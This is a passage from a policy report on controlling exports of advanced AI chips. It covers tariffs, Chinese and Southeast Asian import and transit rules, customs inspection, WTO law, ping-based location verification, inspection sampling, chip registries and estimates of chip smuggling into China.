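The January tariff does not by itself make a chip easier to find or its buyer easier to inspect. An importer who pays it can bring in an H200 with no location check, no registered owner and no promise about its use. A compliance condition would keep that chip out regardless of how much the importer paid.

A government could encourage verification features by waiving the charge for chips that have them. The waiver would save $7,500 a chip, far more than the cost of adding timed replies to a product that already has a secret key and attestation, so most designers would add them. But a buyer with something to hide would pay the charge. On 2,000 H200s, it would add $15 million to the $60 million price, which a state planning a secret training project could easily afford. A waiver is a reasonable way to spread a new feature while some designers still lack it, but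 a government that wants no unregistered chips in the country would have to make verification a condition of import.

The existing exemptions also give importers a reason to lie. A company could declare that 10,000 H200s were for a large US data centre, avoid $75 million in duty and then sell them elsewhere. Customs officials can't detect this from the entry papers. They would need to know where the chips were months later, which BIS also needs to know to detect diversion.

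### How China uses import controls

China has shown that a buyer's government can use import controls against the seller's terms. The Cyberspace Administration of China questioned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over alleged back doors in the H20, citing American proposals for location tracking in exported chips. The Chip Security Act was then a two-month-old bill, and no law required tracking in the H20.

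Chinese officials then discouraged purchases without publishing a ban. In August they reportedly advised companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September they told large internet companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker card that Nvidia had designed for China. Customs officers at major ports began checking shipments for Nvidia chips in the autumn, and later widened the checks to smuggled advanced chips in general. Informal guidance is easy to reverse and gives foreign governments no published rule to challenge, but it also leaves companies unsure what they may buy from month to month.

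The H200 went through a similar cycle. In mid-January 2026, days after BIS eased its licence policy, Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that the chip could not enter China. By the end of the month the Chinese government had approved purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, reportedly of more than 400,000 chips in total, and had given DeepSeek conditional approval.

Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reported that Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. That month, Chinese officials reportedly offered to let companies buy a limited number of chips to train models, perhaps under 200,000 in all, but wanted them to run finished models on Chinese processors.

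The first deliveries in August came with a further restriction. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. A company that put those chips in a Malaysian data centre would meet Beijing's requirement but would be subject to the American rule of November 2026 on supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies.

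If the roughly 600,000 H200s still waiting in Hong Kong in November had all passed through the United States at the assumed price, the import duty would have been $4.5 billion. It would have been due even if China never let the chips in.

The shortage has made smuggling more profitable. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than $100,000 per chip, including its share of the server's price. Small quantities were entering through intermediaries. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful product that complies with US export rules, with a total list price of over $35 billion. China's import curbs have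 kept out most licensed H200s but have not removed the demand for Nvidia's chips.

In the 2025 dispute, the Chinese regulator cited a proposed US requirement as a reason to distrust the product, and any feature requirement could prompt the same objection. A Chinese refusal to admit the chips does no harm if the US aim is to keep them out of China. But verifying an agreement that binds both countries requires China to be willing to admit the chips, and it would probably want its own engineers to examine the feature first.

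### Chips passing through other countries

Import rules usually apply when goods enter a country's market, which chips in transit never do. The chips may stay on the same aircraft, move to another (transhipment), or wait for a few weeks in a bonded warehouse, where goods can be stored without clearing customs. Each stop is an opportunity to change the paperwork. A government that wants to control transit needs a separate rule requiring permits for it.

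Malaysia adopted a rule on 14 July 2025 that requires a strategic trade permit to export, tranship or send in transit any high-performance AI chip of US origin. A Malaysian company could receive 10,000 H200s and sell 2,000 of them to a buyer in Kuala Lumpur without a permit, but it would need one to send those 2,000 to a buyer in Thailand.

The rule relies on a catch-all clause in Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act, which requires a company to notify the authorities 30 days ahead if it knows or has reason to suspect that goods not on the official control list are for a restricted use. This depends on companies being honest, because a smuggler would say it suspected nothing. The term "US origin" also describes an H200 poorly, since customs rules normally assign origin by where a product was made, and TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan. Malaysia clearly meant to cover Nvidia's products, but a performance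 test like the American one would leave less room for dispute and would also cover the South Korean designer's chips.

Malaysia's permit rule did not settle American concerns, and sixteen months later BIS imposed its own licence requirement on chips going there.

Singapore's government, by contrast, says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, although it expects companies there to respect them and will act against fraud. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The case involved about $390 million worth of servers, which had gone on to Malaysia and which the government said might contain Nvidia chips. The charges depended on the alleged lies to the suppliers, so the same law would have been of little use if a trader had told the supplier the truth and the supplier had shipped anyway.

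Most of the products that Nvidia bills to customers in Singapore go straight to other countries. The Singapore government told parliament in February 2025 that invoices to customers there accounted for over a fifth of Nvidia's revenue, while products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1%. Singapore's customs officers could therefore inspect every server that arrived and still miss most of the chips that companies there had bought.

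Taiwan is better placed because most advanced chips are first shipped from there. Besides export permits, it requires permits when listed goods bound for restricted destinations pass through its ports, bonded warehouses or free-trade zones. Officials could ask for AI chips' serial numbers on permit applications and share them with Malaysia, which could compare them with those of the chips that arrive. But the permits depend on official lists of goods, destinations and companies, so a shipper can evade them by declaring a false destination.

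### Finding a chip inside a server

All these rules assume that customs officers can recognise an AI chip, but officers rarely see one. The 10,000 H200s would arrive in 1,250 closed servers, each containing eight chips under large heat sinks. Countries classify traded goods under a shared system of six-digit codes, which lists servers as data-processing machines and loose chips as integrated circuits. A $240,000 AI server can have the same code as an office server worth a few thousand dollars.

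Trade statistics are therefore a poor guide to how many chips a country has received. CCIA found that the number of processing units the United States imported from Mexico fell 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose to about three and a half times its 2019 level. In the first eight months of 2026, the number fell a further 24% year on year, while the total value more than doubled. Judging by unit counts alone, imports of computing power would appear to be shrinking. A high declared value is a better clue, but smugglers can understate the value.

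The January tariff has slightly improved American import records. An importer using the relevant codes must now declare whether the goods fall within the performance bands and, if they do, which exemption applies. The declaration separates H200s and MI325Xs from everything else, but B200s are still grouped with office servers. Customs could add a category for all chips under 3A090 without waiting for the international codes to change, because countries can add their own digits to those codes.

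Officers would still need to check whether a declaration is true. Opening a server takes time and may damage it, so they would inspect a sample. If 10% of the 1,250 servers had the wrong chips or none, a random sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only 12 servers were wrong, that chance would fall to about 25%, and officers would have to open roughly 275 servers to raise it to 95%.

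Serial numbers on the boxes are quick to scan but easy to fake. Attestation gives much stronger proof, but the server must be running. An eight-chip H200 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, more than a port warehouse normally supplies to one machine.

Customs could instead release the servers under a bond and finish the check at the data centre. The United States does something similar with foreign cars that do not meet its safety standards. The importer posts a bond worth 150% of the car's value and generally has 120 days to make the car comply. For chips, the importer would submit the serial numbers before shipment and get the bond back once each chip had answered a signed challenge at its declared address.

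A bond of 150% of a chip's price would be too small to remove the profit from smuggling at October 2026 prices. A smuggler who bought a chip for $30,000 and sold it in China for $100,000 could lose the $45,000 bond and still make $25,000, before shipping costs and leaving aside the risk of prosecution. To remove that profit, the bond would have to be at least $70,000 a chip. An honest importer would get the money back, but would have to arrange $700 million of security for an order of 10,000 chips.

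### What trade law allows

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the main World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on goods. Its Article XI forbids members to restrict imports or exports by means other than duties, taxes and charges. Quotas, import bans, many licensing systems and export licences that limit sales are therefore presumed to violate it. Tariffs fall under Article II, which holds each country to the maximum rates it has promised. The United States promised zero tariffs on computers and most chips under the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, so the January tariff also needs a legal justification.

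Under WTO rules, the United States could more easily defend requiring a feature in every chip sold in the country than requiring it only in imports. The GATT generally treats a border check that enforces a requirement shared by domestic and imported chips as part of an internal regulation, which is lawful if it does not put imports at a disadvantage. A separate WTO agreement on technical standards says the rule must not restrict trade more than its purpose requires. The United States would also have to accept equivalent features from foreign designers, not just Nvidia's version.

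Article XXI, the main exception, lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances. These include war, other emergencies in international relations, and trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment. The United States argues that each country judges for itself whether the exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019, a panel reviewing Russia's limits on Ukrainian goods in transit held that it could decide whether an emergency existed, found that one did, and accepted Russia's defence. In 2022, another panel rejected the American defence of Section 232 tariffs on steel and aluminium because it found no such emergency.

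The security exception is easier to justify for AI chips than for steel, because armed forces can use the chips directly and the United States and China both treat them as strategic. The case is weaker when the chips come from an ally. If the United States refused the South Korean designer's chips because they lacked a location check, it would have to explain why a friendly country's product threatened its security.

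The WTO has not yet ruled on these arguments in a case about chips. China filed a complaint about the American semiconductor export controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO was not a suitable place to deal with national security. South Korea challenged Japan's 2019 controls on chemicals for chip making, but withdrew its complaint in 2023 as relations between the two countries improved. A ruling might not change much, because the WTO's appeals body has lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses can therefore appeal and leave the dispute unresolved, as the United States did over steel.

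## Checking chips after delivery

Once the 10,000 H200s are running in Johor, licensing and customs officials have little contact with them. To check whether the chips stay there, BIS can time signals from them, send inspectors, watch by video, or ask the company to send some back. All of these methods require staff, which BIS is short of, and a record of where each chip should be.

### Timing a chip's reply

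Ping-based location verification times a chip's signed reply to a server at a known place, which engineers call a landmark. A check has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number and returns it.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. Software converts the delay into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

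Light in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), or two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to travel both ways, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is:

D = 200 × t ÷ 2

A reply after 5 ms therefore puts the chip within 500 km. The chip is almost always closer than that, because cables bend, routers delay messages briefly and the chip needs time to sign. These delays loosen the limit but don't make it wrong. For example, 1 ms of signing time would add 100 km to it.

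If BIS rented a server in Singapore, just across the strait from Johor, a 5 ms reply would show that the chip was within 500 km of the server. That would rule out China and Thailand, whose nearest point is a little over 500 km away. It would not show that the chip was in Malaysia, because Singapore and much of Sumatra are also within range. To check the address in the licence, BIS would need a server in or beside the data centre and a much faster reply. A round trip of 0.2 ms, for example, would put the chip within 20 km of that server.

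### Two landmarks near a border

In a simple example, a straight border separates a permitted country from a barred one. Landmark A is on the permitted side, 100 km from the border, and landmark B is 300 km directly behind A, so it is 400 km from the border. A chip that answers A in under 1 ms must be within 100 km of A, so it cannot be across the border. A chip that answers B in under 4 ms must be within 400 km of B, so it cannot be across the border either.

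| Chip | Reply to A | Reply to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between A and B | 2 ms (within 200 km) | 3 ms (within 300 km) | On the permitted side, because of B's reading |
| 50 km inside the barred country | 1.5 ms at best | 4.5 ms at best | Cannot pass either test |
| Halfway between A and B, with a poor connection | 6 ms (within 600 km) | 7 ms (within 700 km) | Location unproven |

The reading from landmark A alone would not rule out that the first chip was smuggled, because a circle of 200 km around A crosses the border. The reading from the more distant landmark does rule it out. The third chip is in the same place as the first, but its replies are so slow that BIS could not tell it from a smuggled chip.

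Slow replies are common on the internet because traffic often takes an indirect route. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report that sets out this method in detail, gives average delays of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far from Seoul.

The same report gives an example using measured delays to a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo took 4.665 ms one way, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka and just rules out China. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 ms, which gives a limit of 4,848 km, although Shanghai is only about 1,400 km from Osaka. With the second reading, officials cannot rule China out and have a reason to ask questions, but they do not have proof that the chip is there.

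A government could base the limit on the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per ms, which no signal can exceed. But the Tokyo chip's limit would then grow to about 1,400 km, and an honest owner would fail the test. In some experiments with real delays, IAPS found that honest owners could fail in more than half of cases.

Showing that a chip is outside China is much easier than finding a chip that could be anywhere. IAPS thought the easier task would need several dozen landmarks at most, mostly close to restricted countries. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide.

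### The cost of a landmark network

Estimates of the cost vary with the size of the network. IAPS tentatively estimated that each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, so fifty servers would cost at most $150,000 to install and $325,000 a year to run. Avellar and Grunewald give higher figures of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 500 servers, or $5,000 to $25,000 per server. If the network covered a million chips, running the servers would cost at most $12.50 per chip per year, compared with a sale price of about $30,000 per chip.

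*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", which probably describes the whole system better than the lower estimates do. Those estimates cover firmware and servers, but each chip that fails a check also has to be investigated, and the investigators' salaries could easily exceed the cost of the servers.

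CSET also compared pings with physical inspections. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise, reports that the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and numbers of diverted chips. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it is unlikely to come from one wrong cost estimate because it held across so many combinations.

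### Weaknesses of the timing check

A chip can respond only when it has power and a network connection, so this method cannot check chips between the factory and the data centre. The roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 could not have responded to a ping if they were still in their boxes. For the Malaysian order, BIS could set a deadline for each chip's first response, such as 30 days after delivery, and treat a missed deadline as seriously as a missing chip. Even with a deadline, BIS would not learn of a theft in transit until weeks later.

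After installation, the owner can switch a chip off or disconnect it, so BIS would need a rule on how long a chip may be out of contact before someone investigates.

An owner who extracted a chip's secret key could also defeat the check. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware rather than by a secret key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

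A skilled adversary may be able to distort the timing or take over a landmark. Placing many landmarks near high-risk areas makes distortion harder, though each one also has to be protected. Slowing a chip's replies doesn't help a smuggler much because, according to AI Frontiers, it makes the area of possible locations suspiciously large. IAPS suggests comparing each chip's delay with its own past readings. If 2,000 chips in Johor had replied in 2 ms for months and then began to take 40 ms, BIS would have a good reason to call the company, even though a changed network route could explain the delay.

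How much these weaknesses matter depends on the owner. A cloud company that wants more American chips has a lot to lose from one false reading, so even an imperfect check should deter it. A shell company has less to lose, but it would have to keep its readings plausible month after month. A state that doesn't mind being discovered would mainly face extra cost and trouble. IAPS compares the method to a spam filter, which people find useful even though some spam gets through.

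### Inspections, video and return requests

Avellar and Grunewald rate methods for locating chips on three scales. A "high" effectiveness rating means that state-linked buyers, shell companies and professional smugglers would all find the method hard to evade. A "low" rating means that a moderately resourced adversary could defeat it alone.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
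| Document tracing | Low | Not invasive | Relatively established |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Established |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Relatively established |
| Video walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive | Relatively established |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | Novel |
| Ping-based verification | High | Not invasive | Novel |

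The two researchers based the ratings on their judgement, not on field tests. The "high" rating for pings seems generous, since the same report describes ways a sophisticated owner could evade them.

CSET asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and concluded that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. It found that video and mail-in inspections, which resemble return requests, were not secure enough. The two reports therefore agree on physical inspections and pings but disagree about return requests.

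In document tracing, an auditor picks chips at random and follows their paperwork from the manufacturer to the data centre. Certification schemes for sustainable commodities work similarly. Avellar and Grunewald would use it mainly to confirm that American companies and their subsidiaries are not selling directly to barred customers.

An on-site inspection also starts with the company submitting documents: its licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors then pick chips at random, compare their serial numbers with the list and photograph what they find. They should also confirm that the equipment works, since US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that smugglers had shown inspectors dummy servers. The most reliable test is to have a running chip sign a random number, as it would for a landmark. Even without a precise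 list, inspectors may notice that a building is too small for 10,000 H200s.

Video is a cheaper way to check chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-evident containers. In a data centre, each camera would have its own cryptographic key to verify its identity, and would stand in view of another camera that would record anyone who interfered with it. In a video walkthrough, an employee carries the camera while the auditor makes unpredictable requests, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code, to expose recordings and AI-generated video. AI-generated video is improving quickly, so CSET's doubts seem justified, and a walkthrough is probably best for clearing up small problems, such as a handful of chips that aren't responding.

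For a return request, BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to courier those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would examine the chips and send them back, and BIS might lend the owner replacements in the meantime. The short deadline makes it likely, but not certain, that the chips were already in the country. The posts would need secure storage and people who can recognise a fake. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

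All of these methods check what the owner has declared. The IAEA missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because its early inspections concentrated on particular facilities. It later began to use a wider range of information about each country. Similarly, even a perfect count of chips at a declared site in Johor would not reveal chips in an undeclared building in Penang. Officials would have to find that building through power use, shipping records or informants.

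### How many chips to check

An inspector does not need to examine all 10,000 chips. Suppose the company has secretly sold 200 of them, or 2%. A random check then has a 98% chance of landing on a chip that is still there. The chance that n checks all do so is 0.98<sup>n</sup>, which first falls below 5% at 149 checks:

1 − 0.98<sup>149</sup> ≈ 0.95

If 200 of a site's 10,000 chips are missing, 149 random checks give BIS a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 2,000 were missing, 14 checks would be enough, and if only 100 were missing, BIS would need 299. The number of checks depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site, so 149 checks would also be enough for a site with 100,000 chips and 2,000 missing.

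Checking 149 chips is enough only if the inspector chooses them, and each should be in a different server because smugglers are likely to remove whole servers, each with eight chips. An inspector who checked all 152 chips in 19 servers would have only about a 32% chance of noticing that 2% of the servers were missing. The checks also have to be reliable. If half of the missing chips had been replaced by copies good enough to pass, BIS would need 299 checks to be equally sure of noticing the loss.

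To have a 95% chance of noticing within 30 days that 1% of the chips are missing, a verifier would need to make 299 random checks a month. A landmark could easily ping all 10,000 chips in that time, but inspectors would have to come back every month.

Return requests would be far too disruptive at 299 a month. Avellar and Grunewald argue that they would add little to the work data centres already do, and cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. The Malaysian company would replace 45 chips a year at that rate, but would receive 3,588 return requests. The argument holds only if BIS asks for a few chips. Ten requests would have an 89% chance of catching a company that had sold 2,000 chips, but only an 18% chance of exposing the theft of 200.

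### Catching a forbidden training run

Shavit used similar arithmetic for a different purpose, which was to work out how many chips an inspector must examine to discover a training run that breaks a limit. A single chip holding an incriminating fingerprint of the model's weights is enough. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds one:

q = (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e<sup>−fM</sup>)

Here H is the number of operations in the forbidden run, a is the number one chip performs in a day, T is the length of the run in days and C is the number of chips the owner has. The first part of the formula is therefore the share of the owner's chips that the run needs. The second part is the chance that a chip in the run saved at least one fingerprint, if chips save f of them a day on average and inspectors come every M days. To catch the run with probability p, inspectors must examine at least s chips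 in each period:

s = [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)] × (M ÷ T)

Take an owner with 10 million H100s who completes the trillion-weight run in 30 days. The run needs 1.47 million chip-days, so it occupies about 49,000 chips, or 0.49% of the total. With one fingerprint every ten days on average and an inspection every 30 days, 95% of those chips would hold evidence, which makes q about 0.47%. For a 90% chance of catching the run, inspectors would have to examine 494 chips every 30 days, or about 6,000 a year. Shavit's own table, which rounds up slightly, has this row:

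| Training run | Operations | H100-days | Checks a year, owner of 100,000 chips | Checks a year, owner of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion-weight model | 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.47 million | 60 | 6,020 |

A fingerprint is evidence against the owner only if the chip saved it after the run had passed the limit. Shavit's method therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. A government could allow for this by setting its target lower.

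The Malaysian company would be much easier to catch because it would need all 10,000 chips for 147 days to finish such a run. A single random check near the end would have about a 95% chance of finding a recent fingerprint. Finding 200 missing chips takes 149 checks because 98% of the chips at the site are where they should be.

Shavit's figures use 2023 assumptions about chip speed (that of an H100) and the world stock (up to 10 million chips). Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of 20.2 million chips would roughly double the checks needed to cover the world, to about 12,000 a year. Nvidia's B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100, so the same training run would occupy fewer than half as many chips and the number of checks would more than double again. More efficient training methods raise the number further.

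By Shavit's original estimate, the scheme would need 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate was for a smaller run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations and assumed 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. That would require 232,000 checks a year, with each inspector doing 1,000.

Until chips can save such evidence, officials can audit a cloud company's records. Avellar and Grunewald propose calculating how much computing each customer received by multiplying the chips' peak speed by the share of that speed used, the time in seconds and the number of chips. A customer that rented 1,000 H200s for 30 days and used 40% of their peak speed would have received about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, three times what it took to train GPT-3.

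The November 2026 rule on remote access sets its threshold by capacity, so to check compliance with it, an auditor would count the chips that Chinese customers could use at one time. The 1,000 H200s would exceed the threshold however little the customer used them. Because a customer can divide its work among several cloud companies, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the companies share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud. Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits as medium in effectiveness.

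### The chip registry

A chip registry would record every chip's serial number, owner and approved location. Pings need the approved location for comparison, and random checks and return requests need a complete list of chips to draw from. The registry would also make pings harder to cheat. IAPS argues that a smuggler would need chips registered close to where they were really running, which is difficult to arrange for large numbers.

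Similarly, a mobile phone network can check each phone's unique number against a register of stolen phones before letting the phone connect.

Nvidia could create a chip's registry entry at the factory, since it already certifies the chip's key. The server builder would add the buyer, and the data centre would add its address when it switched the chip on. At each resale, the old and new owners would both have to confirm the change. The think tank CNAS (2025) argued that BIS could use its existing powers to require notice when controlled chips are exported, reexported or change owners, which would supply much of this information. Avellar and Grunewald warn that covering all reexports would need help from foreign governments, and some may refuse. The largest gap would be chips already sold. BIS could begin with new chips and require owners to register older ones when they sold them or applied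 for more.

Trust in the registry depends partly on who keeps it. If each reseller tracked only its own chips, BIS would have to rely on dishonest resellers to report themselves. CSET therefore recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Nvidia has the best records of its own chips, but it profits from sales that a strict check might stop. BIS has the legal authority, but its technology is outdated and some foreign buyers would not want to report to the US government.

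CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect their reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. The same argument applies to the registry, provided that BIS can search it and penalise false entries.

### BIS, sellers or auditors

BIS can demand access and punish a refusal, but it struggles with the checks it already makes. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) describes an audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general, which found that BIS was not effectively monitoring certain checks on goods shipped to China and Hong Kong. BIS agreed with the recommendations and was working on corrections. Licensing competes for the same staff, and CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report on how staff shortages at BIS could slow chip exports.

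Even the ten extra employees in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the Chip Security Act could regularly inspect only a small number of sites. If all ten worked as inspectors in pairs, and each pair could make 40 visits a year including travel and reports, they could visit 50 sites four times a year, with no time left for silent chips or other work.

Sellers are better placed to do some of the checking, since they already know their customers and often service the equipment. But a seller that discovers a diversion may lose a large customer and draw attention to its own earlier sales. Sellers could reasonably collect inventories and help with pings, while someone else judges the results.

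Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, proposes using for-profit auditors to check chips after delivery. BIS would accredit and oversee the auditors, and importers of certain goods would have to hire one. The auditors would inspect sites and use other methods to look for diversion, and competition would push them to find cheaper ways to do so. The number of inspectors could then grow with the number of chips without a larger BIS budget. No accreditation system exists yet, so BIS would first have to write the standards and approve the firms.

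Importers would prefer a lenient auditor, so BIS could assign auditors instead of letting importers choose, and repeat some of their inspections without warning. If an auditor passed 20 sites that should have failed in a year and BIS rechecked a random tenth of its inspections, BIS would have about an 88% chance of revisiting at least one of those sites. Losing its accreditation as a result would cost the auditor far more than one client's fee.

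Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining the methods, with pings as the first line of detection and visits for high-risk cases. In Johor, a third party might ping every chip daily. If one in a thousand stopped responding each month because of ordinary faults, an auditor would have about ten chips to look into, and a video walkthrough could resolve most of those cases. BIS would send its own inspectors unannounced if 100 chips stopped responding or the company refused a walkthrough.

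CSET supports location verification on balance. It expects that pings, combined with physical inspections to follow up leads, would improve enforcement by showing investigators where to look and making smuggling more expensive. But it warns that the method has "significant shortcomings," which reduce its net value and have received too little attention from policymakers. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added costs could deter some smuggling, but that nobody can know how much.

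Because of these doubts, CSET would at first let companies use any method that met its four criteria. After a testing period, BIS could require the best method or continue to allow a choice. CSET's proposal is stricter than the June 2026 wording of the Chip Security Act, which would also accept a company's periodic written statement that all its chips are accounted for. Such a statement would probably fail CSET's test for security.

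## How chips and computing power escape the controls, and how that shows

Smugglers probably moved several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025 despite the US controls. Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries, which was generally lawful until BIS restricted it in November 2026. A rule on new exports has little effect on the millions of chips already in use, and none on chips China makes for itself.

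### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smugglers usually buy through a company outside China that looks like an ordinary customer, then pay brokers to move the servers to China. They can sell the chips fairly openly there, because Chinese law does not forbid trade in goods under US export controls. CNAS found online listings that implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though it considered the data unreliable.

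Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 466,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. Many were newer and faster than the H100, so the smuggled chips together had the computing power of about 660,000 H100s (290,000 to 1.6 million). That would be roughly a third of the AI computing power in China and 3% of the world's.

The researchers estimated this total in two ways. First, they took the cases in indictments and news reports, which involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Second, they multiplied the likely number of dealers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000). The first method gave a median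 of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second gave 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two, giving more weight to the reported cases.

A simplified version of the calculation from reported cases shows why the range is so wide. Suppose that three-quarters of the chips in the largest case (Super Micro) reached China, half of those in the second largest (Megaspeed), and all of the rest. That makes about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Taking off a fifth for inaccurate reporting leaves 153,000. The total then depends on how much smuggling comes to light:

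| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 191,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 10% | 1.53 million |

Epoch AI used 25% as its central assumption, based partly on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) because nobody has measured the rate for chips. The total also depends heavily on the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, which make up 89% of the reported H100-equivalents.

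CNAS put the number for 2024 at around 140,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's 169,000. But Epoch AI based its dealer calculation on the CNAS method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

Trade records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 107,000 chips. Some of the gap may reflect ordinary servers or differences in how the two countries keep records. But smugglers have more reason to hide a shipment from Malaysian customs than from Chinese customs, so smuggling would likely produce a gap in this direction.

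### The Super Micro indictment

In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server builder, including an executive and a senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that they arranged the sale of $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, called Company-1, and that brokers sent most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction on to China. It explicitly traces $510 million worth to China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the scheme involved about 80,000 chips, roughly half of them B200s.

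To deceive inspectors, the defendants allegedly filled the site with non-working copies of servers that had already gone to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the copies carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. During the inspection, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Inspectors who only read the labels could have counted every server as present, but a check that required a signed reply from each server would have exposed the copies.

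Company-1's orders were also suspicious because, according to the indictment, it could not store or use all the servers it was buying. Anyone who compared the orders with its floor space and power supply could have noticed this before the first inspection. BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1, but the allegations became public only much later.

The Justice Department arrested an executive of the company. The charges were still unproven when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, and Epoch AI allowed that only half of the $2.5 billion in servers may have been diverted.

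### Other smuggling cases

The Super Micro case was unusual mainly for its size. Gregory Allen of CSIS told a House committee in 2025 that journalists had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks in mid-2024. Each network provided evidence of completed H100 deals worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers copied serial numbers from servers they had already sent to China and put them on other servers before an inspection, the same method that prosecutors later described in the Super Micro case.

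Inspections by sellers have also failed. Epoch AI's list of diverted chips includes an order of about 2,400 chips, worth $120 million, that was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check the installation. The list also includes a much smaller case, in which a college student handled six chips.

Some alleged schemes began inside the United States. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on tracking chips through mobile networks, describes two in California. In August 2025, prosecutors charged two people with sending Nvidia chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. On 1 October 2026, officers arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through the same two countries with false paperwork about the end users.

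If the allegations are true, a feature requirement that applies only to exports would miss shipments like these. The servers in the Earthmade case also contained RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming cards, so smugglers see enough demand for consumer products to take the risk.

Investigators reconstructed these schemes from shipping and payment records months or years later. In the August 2025 case, the alleged exports ran from October 2022 to July 2025. Over such a period a smuggler can earn enough to offset the penalty for being caught, and the chips stay in China whatever the court decides.

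### The Megaspeed allegations

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, has bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 of them by November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports.

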